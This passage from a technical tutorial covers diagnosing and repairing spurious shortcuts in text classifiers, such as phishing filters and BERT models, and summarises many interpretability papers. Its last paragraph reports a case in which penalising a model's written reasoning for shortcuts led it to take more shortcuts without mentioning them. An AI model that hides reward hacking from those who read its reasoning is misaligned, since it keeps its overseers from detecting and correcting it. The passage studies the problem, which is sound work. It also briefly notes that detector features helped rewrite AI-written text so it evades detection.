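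A model's shortcut can also rely on words that look sensible. In another test, the models had to rate how a beer feels in the mouth, but each review also described its smell, and the ratings for feel and smell matched in the training data. Llama 3's score fell from 0.67 to 0.44 when the ratings no longer matched. Highlights on "incredible smell" would look reasonable in a beer review, so a developer would have to remember that the model wasn't supposed to rate smell.

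### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Bastings and colleagues knew which tokens they had planted. A precision of 0.99 shows that these tokens reached the top of the list, but it doesn't show that someone who didn't know about them would recognise a problem.

Adebayo and colleagues studied that situation in 2022 by training models on X-rays of hands and knees and photos of dogs to rely on a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on the signal if adding it to other images made the model predict the associated category more than 85% of the time. For a normal model, the figure was below 10%.

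On the dog photos, the plain gradient matched the tag's position with a score of 0.71 for the model that used the tag and 0.76 for the model that didn't, where 1 is a perfect match. On the hand X-rays, the figures were 0.65 and 0.56. A visible tag apparently gets a high score whether or not the model uses it, and an unusual name in an email might too. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blur.

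In one user study, people who didn't know what to look for rated how willing they were to recommend a model that had learned a shortcut. Their median rating was 4 out of 5 when they saw only the model's predictions, and still 3 when they also saw attributions.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) counters that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing different kinds of explanation. The dispute is about how much information explanations contain, but a developer also has to notice that information. It is therefore safer to test a list of features, such as names, footers, length and style, than to wait for an explanation to highlight something odd.

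Once you suspect a token is spurious, it helps to explain the classifications of documents that contain it. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) applied SHAP to features inside GPT-2, using pairs of sentences that differed only in a known sentiment cue. SHAP scored 0.79 at locating an inserted cue but only 0.52 at locating a deleted one, where 0.5 is chance. They conclude that agreement between attributions can't replace a direct causal test.

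### A decision procedure

For the email that mentions Marta, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. **Remove and swap.** Collect about 100 emails that contain the name, from both categories. Score each one as it is, without the name, and with another first name in its place. If removing "Marta" lowers the phishing score but replacing her with "Julia" doesn't, the classifier is responding to the presence of a name or to the gap in the sentence.
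2. **Insert.** Add the name to 100 matched safe emails in a natural place, such as "Thanks, Marta". Add "Julia" to a second copy of each email as a control. Have someone confirm that the emails are still safe. If only "Marta" raises the score, she is a spurious token in those emails.
3. **Test combinations.** If neither step changes the score much, repeat both after removing the other high-scoring words, and calculate the interaction for the most likely pairs.
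4. **Compare methods.** Run one method that removes words and one that uses gradients, and make sure they explain the same target score. If the direct edits show no effect and only one method highlights the name, that method is the likely cause. If both highlight it, the edits still decide.
5. **Run a planted control.** Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same language model after adding a made-up name to about 1% of the training emails, always with the label "phishing". Use emails with randomly assigned labels to confirm that this copy follows the name and that a clean copy doesn't. Then see how often the attribution method ranks the name first in each copy. A high rank in the clean copy is a false alarm.
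6. **Edit whole documents.** If the highlights look sensible but the classifier fails on new emails, add neutral sentences, remove the formatting, reorder paragraphs or rewrite some emails in a more casual style, and watch the score.

The control has to use the same architecture because a method that works on one model can fail on another, as the BERT and LSTM results show. Models of different types can also make the same predictions for different reasons, as *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found by comparing attributions for 93,510 pairs of models on 24 datasets. Finding a planted name with LIME in a small BERT model is therefore little evidence that LIME would find it in a company's fine-tuned Llama.

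## Finding what the classifier relies on across many documents

A developer who suspects that the classifier relies on the name "Marta" can remove it from a hundred emails and check whether the output changes. If the developer has no particular word in mind, the explanations for many separate emails are a good place to look for candidates. It helps to group the errors, add up the word scores, and count how often each word appears with each label. These steps only produce candidate words, so the developer still has to change the text and run the classifier again to learn whether it uses them.

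### From word scores to suspects

Errors are easier to interpret in groups, such as safe emails that the filter labeled as phishing, but each group needs to be compared with correctly classified documents. For example, finding a legal footer in 60% of the wrongly flagged emails doesn't suggest that the footer caused the errors if 60% of the correctly classified safe emails also contain one.

Adding up word scores sounds simple, but the ranking depends on how the developer does it. Suppose 1,000 explained emails give these scores:

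| Word | Emails containing it | Score in each | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 900 | 0.01 | 9.0 | 0.01 |
| Marta | 20 | 0.30 | 6.0 | 0.30 |
| Kowalski | 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| invoice | 200 | 0.20 in half, −0.20 in half | 0 | 0 |

The sum ranks "the" first because it is so common, and the average ranks "Kowalski" first because of a single email. Both give "invoice" a zero, although it affected the classifier's output on 200 emails. Ignoring the signs would raise the average for "invoice" to 0.20, and including only words that appear in at least ten emails would remove "Kowalski".

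Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, tried to separate good reasons for a classification from bad ones. They scored the words in reviews by BERT's attention weights, averaged the scores with a penalty for rare words, and compared the resulting ranking with one from another kind of review. A word like "great" should matter in both, so they treated words that mattered in only one, such as "Spielberg" in film reviews, as suspect. This comparison also flags good reasons such as "delicious", which matters only for restaurants, so they then replaced each suspect word with synonyms and cleared the words for which this hardly changed the accuracy.

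The table shows how many of the top ten words human annotators judged to be bad reasons, meaning words that don't determine the sentiment.

| Reviews | Word scores only | After comparing datasets | After trying synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| Yelp | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| Kitchen products | 70% | 100% | 100% |

The annotators didn't judge whether BERT used the words. The synonym swaps come closer to testing that. In one kitchen review, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed BERT's label from negative to positive. But the new sentence was about keeping "loaf I made fresh", so BERT may have reacted to the odd grammar.

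Counting words and labels needs no classifier at all. If "Marta" appears in 40 of 500 phishing emails and 5 of 500 safe ones, the odds ratio is:

(40 / 5) / (460 / 495) = 8.6

A ratio of 1 would mean no association. The 8.6 describes the emails, so it would be the same for every classifier trained on them, including one that ignores names. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) make this objection to relying on counts, and add that simple word counts can't reveal more abstract patterns, such as how many words two sentences share.

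Their own procedure therefore ends by masking high-scoring words to see whether the label changes. They trained BERT on 5,000 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, and added up each word's scores across the tweets it misclassified. Apart from known hateful words, the highest-scoring tokens included "you", "the", "white", "@" and "!". Masking "white" changed BERT's label for 33.3% of the tweets containing it. The figure was 13.6% for "you", 12.7% for "the" and 7.6% for "!", compared with 1.8% for a random token.

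How much a classifier appears to rely on a feature depends on how the feature is edited. Pezeshkpour and colleagues also took 100 film reviews that contained a numerical rating, the shortcut that Ross and colleagues had noticed. Deleting the rating changed the label of 9% of the reviews, but reversing it, for example from 1 to 9, changed the label of 34%. Most of the larger effect evidently comes from adding a misleading rating rather than removing the original.

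### A phishing classifier and a misread newsletter

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026) investigated why phishing classifiers fail on unfamiliar emails. They fine-tuned three open models on about 33,700 emails from the Enron collection. They also fine-tuned each model on a mixture that combined these emails with 6,600 from the older SpamAssassin collection and 18,600 from a modern phishing collection. The table gives weighted F1, which is the average of the two categories' F1 scores, weighted by the number of emails in each.

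| Model | Mixture, before fine-tuning | Trained and tested on Enron | Trained and tested on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.588 | 0.783 | 0.665 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.502 | 0.597 | 0.913 |
| Mistral | 0.705 | 0.809 | 0.838 |

Bobe and colleagues conclude that Gemma benefits from varied data and that Llama can't combine it. Gemma clearly learned a lot from the mixture. The evidence for the conclusion about Llama is weaker, because the drop from 0.783 to 0.665 reflects a change in the test emails as well as the training emails. Replies that didn't begin with "SPAM" or "LEGIT" also counted as errors, so formatting may explain some of the difference.

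Bobe and colleagues then looked at PartitionSHAP scores for some of Gemma's mistakes. In one, Gemma classified the SearchSecurity newsletter as legitimate, although it was labelled spam. "Security" and "Industry News" counted towards "legitimate" and outweighed "FREE" and "SPONSOR", which counted towards "spam". From cases like this, they conclude that Gemma treats a professional style as a sign that an email is legitimate.

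That is plausible, but the evidence is a handful of emails that an analyst selected. Bobe and colleagues suggest that software could add up SHAP scores over thousands of errors, but they didn't do this or rewrite any newsletters in a casual style to see whether the label changed. They acknowledge that their data contains many wrong labels, and a security newsletter with a sponsor could easily be legitimate. They also give two explanations that are hard to reconcile. They say the formal Enron emails taught Gemma to treat formal writing as a sign of legitimate email, but also that Enron's many forwarded jokes and chain letters taught it to treat unusual formatting and instructions the same way.

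The signs of the scores are inconsistent too. According to the formula, a positive score is evidence of spam, but in the discussion of the newsletter, positive scores are evidence of a legitimate email. "MONEY" also has a negative score in an email that Gemma correctly called spam. The colour key in the figures makes the intended meaning clear, but anyone adding up the scores would first need to determine which sign indicates spam.

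A more basic problem with the label audit is that Gemma did it. Gemma flagged an email whenever its classification differed from the label and its confidence was above 91%. It flagged 9,834 of 54,743 emails (18%), including 22% of the modern collection, 17% of Enron and 1% of SpamAssassin. Some of the labels are certainly wrong, such as "legitimate" for a Nigerian prince scam. But a mismatch can also be Gemma's mistake, and Bobe and colleagues acknowledge that people still need to check the flagged emails.

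There are two reasons to doubt the 18%. First, Gemma's accuracy on the mixed test emails was 91.3%, so it disagreed with only 8.7% of those labels, confidently or not. Second, Bobe and colleagues describe the modern collection as containing only phishing. If so, the 4,038 emails flagged there are phishing emails that Gemma missed, not labelling errors. Reading 200 randomly chosen flagged emails would show what share are mislabelled, to within about 7 percentage points.

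Finally, Bobe and colleagues looked for attention heads that respond to particular tricks. They compared attention maps for a legitimate email and a copy with one suspicious feature added. In one head, which they named the "Suspicious Link Detector", the word "here" attended strongly to the start of a numerical web address. The map shows only where the head attends, although they call it evidence of a direct causal link. They never switched the head off to see whether the spam score fell. They also didn't provide the same maps from Gemma before fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning created the behaviour.

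### Testing patterns by editing them out

A stricter procedure comes from Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*. Its main test uses MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. BERT and RoBERTa both learned from this dataset. The procedure works as follows:

1. **Propose patterns.** GPT-4o reads small batches from 5,000 training examples, without their labels, and suggests superficial patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any example.
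2. **Clean the list.** Another model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches its description, and GPT-4o repairs it if necessary. Software merges duplicates. This reduced 625 patterns to 172.
3. **Count, then count again.** The software tests whether each pattern goes with a label, correcting for the number of tests. The association must have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and must reappear in examples set aside for this purpose. The ten patterns with the best combination of strength, frequency and precision go forward.
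4. **Screen the classifier.** Among examples where the pattern points to the wrong label, the classifier must choose that label more often than it does when the pattern is absent.
5. **Edit the pattern out.** GPT-4o makes a small edit that should remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen checks the label.
6. **Measure the shift.** The classifier counts as using the pattern if the probability of the associated label falls by more than 3 percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01.

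The table gives the results for all ten patterns. The drops appear to be for BERT, since some are larger than those Ravuru and Srivastava describe for RoBERTa.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Edited examples | Fall in probability (points) | Used by BERT | Used by RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Follows | 3.49 | 106 | 15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Shared words exceed half the shorter sentence | Follows | 3.18 | 188 | 13.2 | Yes | Yes |
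| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | Follows | 3.08 | 141 | 11.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | 421 | 7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "Never", "nothing" or similar in only one sentence | Contradicts | 5.58 | 152 | 8.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | Neither | 3.26 | 93 | 11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "is" or similar, then "no" or "none" | Contradicts | 5.39 | 78 | 6.8 | Yes | No |
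| "And", "but" or "however", then "never" or "always" | Contradicts | 3.35 | 75 | 6.7 | Yes | No |
| Absolute words in both, negative in only one | Contradicts | 8.05 | 47 | 10.1 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | Contradicts | 10.01 | 27 | 7.4 | No | No |

BERT used nine of the patterns and RoBERTa six, and this held for all three training seeds. Both models learned from the same data, so the odds ratios can't explain the difference. RoBERTa's probability hardly changed for "there" followed by "no".

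The result in the last row leaves open whether the models use the pattern with the highest odds ratio. Neither model passed the test for it, but there were only 27 edited examples, and the fall of 7.4 points was larger than for two patterns that passed. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that the test had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of this size. At their threshold of 0.01, an 80% chance would take about 120 examples. Most examples with this pattern probably also have the one in the row above, which BERT did use.

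The patterns that passed are also somewhat doubtful, because some edits may have changed the correct label. A human reviewer checked 50 of the edited sentence pairs and judged that 45 clearly kept their correct label. The other five were borderline, as when "never" became "rarely". If a tenth of the edits changed the label and the model's probability fell by 70 points each time, that alone would lower the average by 7 points. But the edits don't automatically lower the probability, or RoBERTa would have passed on all ten patterns. Rewording the same examples without removing the pattern would be a useful control.

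Film reviews gave a very different result. Every pattern on the final list was a group of words with an obvious sentiment, such as "superb" and "excellent". The odds ratios averaged about 5, but BERT used none of the five patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava could test on short reviews and none of the eight on long ones. The probability fell by less than 1 point on average. When GPT-4o replaced "superb" but kept the review positive, BERT still classified it as positive.

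Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because sentiment words bear directly on the task. The result comes from one model and one seed, and it doesn't rule out shortcuts in the review classifiers. The patterns didn't include numerical ratings, which Pezeshkpour and colleagues had edited to change many labels.

For online comments labelled as toxic or not, all ten patterns passed the test for both models. Six of them included words for groups of people, such as "black" or "muslim", although the procedure had no labels for these groups. Removing the patterns lowered the probability of "toxic" by 24 to 67 points. Removing insults such as "idiot", which are surely real evidence of toxicity, lowered it the most. The test shows that the classifier uses a pattern, but someone still has to decide whether the classifier should use it.

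#### Repairs based on the patterns

Because each pattern is a piece of code, it can also sort the training data into groups used to repair the classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava tried several repair methods. For sentence pairs, they tested the repaired classifier on HANS, a test set in which words shared by the two sentences are a misleading clue. For comments, they measured the lowest accuracy across combinations of label and group.

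| Task and model | Before repair | Best repair |
|---|---|---|
| HANS, BERT | 52.4% | 65.0% |
| HANS, RoBERTa | 74.5% | 78.6% |
| Comments, worst group, BERT | 59.0% | 71.8% |
| Comments, worst group, RoBERTa | 55.7% | 72.1% |

An earlier repair that used hand-labelled groups reached 70.1% on the comments. The method that worked best on the comments retrains only the last layer. It did no better than the original model on sentence pairs, and for BERT it lowered average accuracy on the comments from 92.6% to 91.0%.

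Better patterns helped with this method. With groups based on single words associated with a label, BERT's worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, or 68.2% if the words first passed the same statistical checks. But with another repair method, the single words did better, at 69.3% against 66.0%. Testing each pattern separately contributed little to the repair. Including the one pattern that failed this test on BERT lowered accuracy from 71.8% to 70.7%, a difference smaller than the variation between seeds. The edits are therefore useful mainly for finding out what the classifier uses.

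The procedure can find only patterns that can be written in a line of code, which excludes topic and most kinds of style. It would probably miss the professional tone that Bobe and colleagues suspected. When an example contains several patterns, GPT-4o removes them together, so the measured drop may overstate the effect of each one. The three versions of shared words in the table are probably closer to one shortcut than to three separate ones.

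### Training examples that influenced a prediction

A suspicious word raises the question of where the classifier learned it. The most direct way to find out would be to retrain the classifier without each training email in turn, but this usually takes far too much computation, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) points out. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the effect from gradients. For a model with a single adjustable weight, the influence of a training example is:

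(gradient of the loss on the new text × gradient of the loss on the training example) / curvature of the training loss

The loss is a number that falls as the model becomes more confident in a chosen category. For the new text, that category is the one the model predicted. If the gradient is −0.4 for the new text and −0.6 for the training example, and the curvature is 2, the influence is (−0.4 × −0.6) / 2 = 0.12. Both texts push the weight in the same direction, so removing the training example should make the model less confident in its prediction. If the training example's gradient were +0.6 instead, the influence would be −0.12. A real model has millions of weights, so the curvature becomes a table so large that software can only approximate it.

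The mathematics guarantees accurate influence estimates only for models simpler than BERT, so *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) checked the estimates by retraining. Removing the 10% of training examples with the most positive influence lowered BERT's confidence in its film review predictions by 6.0%, compared with 1.7% for a random 10%. For sentence pairs, confidence fell by 11.6%, while random removal made almost no difference. Scoring 10,000 training examples for one new text took about ten minutes on a graphics card.

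Influential training examples can reveal patterns that word scores miss. BERT correctly predicted that "The secretary encouraged the manager" follows from "The manager was encouraged by the secretary". The most influential training pairs had nothing to do with managers, but the two sentences in each pair shared most of their words, and one pair was the same sentence twice. This suggested that BERT was relying on shared words rather than an understanding of the passive.

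They can even show that something missing from the text caused an error. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes an image classifier trained on pictures of sheep with a red patch. It mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow. Highlighting parts of that picture couldn't reveal the missing patch, but the most influential training pictures showed sheep with patches. A phishing filter could make the same mistake if every genuine notice in its training data had a certain footer and a new genuine notice didn't.

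Han and colleagues caution that a pattern in the influential examples doesn't prove that the model used it. One reason, according to *Under the Influence* (2026), is that a training example may score highly because it shares some other feature with the new text. Emails that mention Marta, for example, might be influential because they all come from the same mailing list. The paper uses controlled training data to test how often this happens. For large language models, the influence estimates themselves are also in doubt. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed examples or changed their weight.

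People also find whole training examples hard to use. Pezeshkpour and colleagues planted misleading words in film reviews and asked nine graduate students to find them. For each kind of explanation, the students worked from ten misclassified reviews and could test their guesses on the model.

| What the students saw | Planted words identified |
|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% |
| Highlighted words in the misclassified review | 31.6% |
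| Influential training reviews with highlighted words | 47.0% |

Most students who saw only the training reviews gave up early. Highlighting the words that made those reviews influential helped a great deal, although nine people are too few to measure the effect precisely. The students with the best results also tested the most guesses, an average of 29 each. The method needs misclassified documents that involve the shortcut, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues consider this its biggest limitation.

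A developer can also look for the training stage at which a shortcut appeared. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) does this for a toxicity classifier that associates words for race, gender and religion with toxic comments. A developer could use the result to identify which stage to change, even if no single comment is responsible for the shortcut.

### Concept features inside the model

Words are sometimes too small a unit for describing what a classifier has learned. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that can be used to find larger units. It learns to reconstruct the classifier's internal activations for each token from a small selection of features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept.

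*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool for examining these features. Its example is a BERT model that classifies news articles as world, sports, business, or science and technology. The autoencoder turns BERT's 768 numbers per token into 6,144 features, of which only eight can be active at once. One feature responds to sports statistics and another to hostages.

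There are too many features (6,144) to read through, so SAEfarer ranks them by how often they occur with a chosen prediction or error. For example, a developer can choose science and technology articles misclassified as "business". SAEfarer then ranks the features by the percentage of articles activating each one that have this error. This groups errors by concept without anyone having to name the concepts in advance.

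Five PhD students tried the tool for 30 minutes each. They found the rankings helpful, but they wanted to see whole articles because the short excerpts didn't show whether some apparent errors came from wrong labels. Some features had no clear meaning, and others were clear only when strongly active. For example, a feature for the Space Shuttle also responded weakly to the word "shuttled" in an unrelated article. The rankings count weak and strong responses equally.

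Kerrigan and colleagues point out that the rankings show only correlation. A feature may be common in misclassified articles because those articles are about a difficult subject. A developer could test whether the feature contributes to the errors by setting it to zero inside the classifier and checking whether the predictions change.

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) ran such tests in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, on classifiers that distinguish AI-written from human text. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from Gemma 2 2B, and another language model wrote a short description of each feature. They kept the features whose descriptions accurately predicted where the feature would be active, then trained a linear classifier on them. Its output is a sum of feature contributions, much like the sum of word contributions that exactly explains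 a linear word-count model's output.

Some features are very specific. In a detector for AI-written peer reviews, one feature responds to double colons after bold headings. It was active in 11 human reviews and 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o. Another, which responds to "seem" and "seems" in opinions, was active in 59,993 human reviews and 1,133 AI-written ones. Dugan and colleagues suspected that their detectors were using shortcuts because every one they trained was nearly perfect on this dataset. They think a consistent formatting habit may still be a fair clue, and leave the decision to whoever runs the detector. Relying on such a habit could cause the detector to mislabel a review by a human who formats reviews the same way.

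To check the descriptions, a language model rewrote documents to remove one described feature at a time. The rank correlation between the effect on the detector and the feature's calculated importance was 0.69 to 0.81 for peer reviews but only 0.36 to 0.62 for a more varied collection of texts. In another test, the language model received the list of active features and tried to make AI-written documents pass as human. After three rounds, it succeeded for 60% to 100% of the documents, depending on the detector and the dataset. When it was simply asked to make the documents sound more human, it succeeded for at most 8.7%. The features therefore seem to cover much of what the detectors use, although the same list would help someone trying to evade detection.

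The descriptions are often too broad. In an informal check, about half of them matched their features almost perfectly, while the rest also covered text that didn't activate the feature. For example, if a feature activates on "Tom" only after "Hello", and "Tom" never appears in any other context in the data, the description will probably mention only "Tom".

The readable detector is a new classifier, so its explanations don't automatically apply to the original. On the varied collection, the version built from the original detector had nearly the same F1 score as the original on familiar texts (96.8 compared with 98.0), and both scored about 75 on the final test set of unfamiliar texts. A version built from Gemma without fine-tuning it as a detector scored 92.2 on that test set, so it must have classified many texts differently. A company could reasonably use that version instead, but its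 features wouldn't explain the original detector's mistakes.

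## Correcting the classifier and checking the correction

How to fix a classifier depends on why it makes mistakes. If nearly all the safe emails used to train a phishing filter have the same footer, retraining it on more such emails won't help. Removing the footer won't fix mistakes caused by wrong labels.

| Cause | Repair | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| A header or footer gives away the category | Strip it from every email and retrain | A reliable rule for finding it |
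| Labels are wrong | Correct them and retrain | Someone to read the emails |
| A harmless feature goes with one category | Add documents that break the link | New or edited documents |
| A word misleads the classifier wherever it appears | Remove the word and retrain | A list of such words |
| The classifier has learned good evidence but gives a shortcut too much weight | Retrain the last layer on balanced groups | Emails sorted by category and shortcut |
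| A word misleads the classifier, but removing it would lose information | Penalise its attribution during training | Access to the training process |

### Changing the training documents

Suppose a company trains a phishing filter on 1,000 safe emails, 900 of which have the company's legal footer, and 1,000 phishing emails, 10 of which have it. The filter learns to treat the footer as a sign that an email is safe. A criminal can then get past the filter by copying the footer, while genuine emails from outside the company go to junk.

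Stripping the footer works only if the developer does it both in training and in use. Without retraining, the filter would count the missing footer against every stripped email, as it learned to do from the original training data. A careless stripping rule can also delete too much. For example, deleting everything below a row of dashes would remove a reply that someone typed there.

If the developer keeps the footer, the training data must no longer associate it with "safe". Adding 890 phishing emails with the footer would put it in 900 emails of each category, so the footer would no longer predict either one, but a missing footer would still be a strong clue because 990 of the emails without it would be phishing and only 100 safe. Using each of the original 2,000 emails twice, once with the footer and once without, solves this because each category then has 1,000 emails with the footer and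 1,000 without. The pasted footers have to look like real ones, or the filter may learn some oddity of the pasting instead.

To correct labels, developers often start with emails where the classifier disagrees with the label. This saves reading, but it misses the wrong labels that the classifier has learned to reproduce. Developers can estimate how many wrong labels remain by also checking a random sample.

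### Removing words over several rounds

Deleting a word from the training data stops the classifier from learning from it, and people can suggest which words to delete without understanding machine learning. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this on the newsgroups classifier that had learned from header lines. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant saw ten posts, with ten highlighted words in each, and marked the words the next classifier should ignore.

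Ten people did the first round, which produced ten classifiers. Five people then worked on each of these, giving 50 classifiers, and a third round gave 250. A full set of rounds took 310 sessions. The participants didn't know that the researchers would test the classifiers on web pages about the same two topics.

The original classifier got 57.3% of the web pages right. Average accuracy rose after every round, but Ribeiro and colleagues show the later results only in a graph. Each round took a participant 3.6 minutes on average, so three rounds took under 11 minutes. The classifiers improved more when software chose posts whose explanations covered many important words than when it chose posts at random. With the chosen posts, three rounds removed about 200 words. Of these, 174 were picked by at least half of the participants, and 68 were picked by all of them.

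Header words are fairly easy to reject, but removing "Marta" from a phishing filter is riskier because her name may be real evidence in some emails. Repeated rounds of correction also matter because removing one shortcut can lead the classifier to another, as when posters' names replaced the headers.

### Retraining the last layer

A classifier may have learned the right evidence but give it too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found this in an image classifier that used backgrounds to tell water birds from land birds. Its accuracy was 73.8% on the worst group, meaning the combination of bird and background it classified least accurately, such as water birds on land. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, its worst-group accuracy rose to 93.7%, so it had learned to recognise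 the birds.

Their repair replaces only the network's last layer, which turns internal numbers into logits. They train the new layer on equal numbers of documents from each group. For the phishing filter, the groups would be safe and phishing emails, each with and without the footer. The footer then no longer predicts the category, so training should give it little weight.

| Task, with BERT | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
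|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |
| Sentence pairs | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |

The repair lowered average accuracy on the comments by almost 5 points. Some loss is expected, because a shortcut helps on documents that follow the usual pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava's repairs had similarly varied results, with last-layer retraining helping on comments but not on sentence pairs.

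The balanced groups are essential. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found no improvement when the documents used for retraining had the same group proportions as the original training set. But balanced groups can be hard to get. If only 10 phishing emails contain the footer, a balanced set has 40 emails, very few for setting the 1,536 weights of a two-category BERT head. Kirichenko and colleagues reduce this problem by favouring solutions that use few of the internal numbers and by averaging the weights from ten balanced samples.

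The method also can't recover information that the earlier layers lost. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) therefore retrains a classifier on features selected from all the layers, and reports better worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

Chew and colleagues also doubt that changing the last layer is enough, because fine-tuning had moved the model's representation of "movie" close to those of words like "disappointing". They instead add a penalty during fine-tuning for every change to the language model's original weights. They compared the two methods on Amazon reviews, after training on data in which every review containing "book" was positive and every review containing "movie" was negative.

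| Training | Accuracy where the shortcut works | Accuracy on reviews with these words and normal labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.7% | 53.3% |
| Last layer retrained on 5% of the unbiased reviews | 93.6% | 83.1% |
| Last layer retrained on all the unbiased reviews | 93.4% | 88.9% |
| Penalty on changes to the model | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on unbiased reviews | 94.8% | 95.6% |

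The penalty did better than last-layer retraining, even though it used no unbiased reviews. But this shortcut had no exceptions in the training data, which is an especially hard case for last-layer retraining. Kirichenko and colleagues found that networks reliably kept the right evidence when the shortcut had some exceptions. A developer who can collect a few hundred balanced emails could reasonably try retraining the last layer first, because it takes only minutes.

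### Penalising the explanation

*Dynamically Refined Regularization for Improving Cross-corpora Hate Speech Detection* (2022) points out that masking suspect words can remove substantial information. One alternative is to leave the words in the text and penalise the classifier for giving them high attribution scores. Training then minimises:

classification loss + λ × sum over marked words of (attribution score − target score)²

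The target score is the attribution someone wants a word to have. If the target for "Marta" is 0 and its actual score is 0.6, the word adds 0.36λ to the total. Reducing the score to 0.1 cuts that to 0.01λ. A larger λ gives the explanation more weight relative to getting the label right.

*XMD* (Lee, Kadakia and colleagues, 2022) is an early open-source tool built around this kind of penalty. It highlights words in one text or ranks them over the whole dataset. The user clicks on a word to lower or raise its importance, which sets its target to 0 or 1. The tool then retrains the classifier and lets the user download it.

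With one version of the penalty, accuracy on sentences from film reviews rose from 93.4% to 94.0%. On texts from other sources, it rose from 89.1% to 92.3% for Amazon reviews, from 89.0% to 94.4% for Yelp reviews, and from 82.0% to 94.0% for full film reviews. On hate speech, penalising words for groups of people in correctly classified posts raised accuracy on one outside test set from 88.2% to 90.1% but lowered it on another from 64.5% to 62.3%.

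For these accuracy tests, Lee and colleagues simulated the feedback from existing human highlights and a list of group words instead of having people click on words. In a separate test, two graduate students took about 60 seconds per text with XMD and 110 seconds to highlight words without it.

### How a penalty can change only the explanation

A classifier can satisfy the penalty and still use the shortcut. Suppose the penalty applies to attention in the top layer. A lower layer can copy information about "Marta" to the position of "Thanks", and the top layer can then read it there without attending to her name. A penalty on gradients has a similar weakness, since a gradient can be zero where the score has levelled off, even if deleting the word would change the score a lot.

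Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, checked for this by applying the penalty to one attribution method's explanations and then explaining the classifier with other methods. They used the same film-review sentences as Lee and colleagues and trained each version 15 times. The first five rows of the table show how well each method ranked the words people had highlighted, where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance. ALTI and DecompX follow information through several layers. The stricter penalty requires the explanation to come close to the best match that training could achieve.

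| Measure | No penalty | Penalty on top-layer attention | Strict penalty on attention rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 89.1 |
| Gradient times input | 50.7 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 87.9 |
| DecompX | 57.5 | 57.8 | 81.3 |
| F1, film-review sentences | 94.4 | 94.3 | 91.1 |
| F1, Yelp reviews | 94.4 | 95.1 | 92.4 |

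The penalty on top-layer attention greatly improved the explanation it targeted but barely changed the others, apart from a small rise for ALTI. The strict penalty on attention rollout, which combines attention across all the layers, changed every explanation but made the classifier less accurate on both kinds of text, perhaps because the words that people highlight don't contain all the useful evidence.

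Better accuracy on new text doesn't prove that the classifier now relies on the right words either. The attention penalty slightly improved the Yelp result even though most of the other explanations hardly changed. Ferreira and colleagues think the penalty helps partly by making bad training runs less common. Without any penalty, their classifiers averaged an F1 of 91.0 on full film reviews, with a standard deviation of 4.4 between runs. XMD's starting score of 82.0% may therefore have been partly bad luck, which would exaggerate its 12-point gain.

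These results come from one language model and one task, but the risk extends beyond word scores. Google described a similar case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). When a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached a model's written reasoning, openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

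### Who gives the feedback

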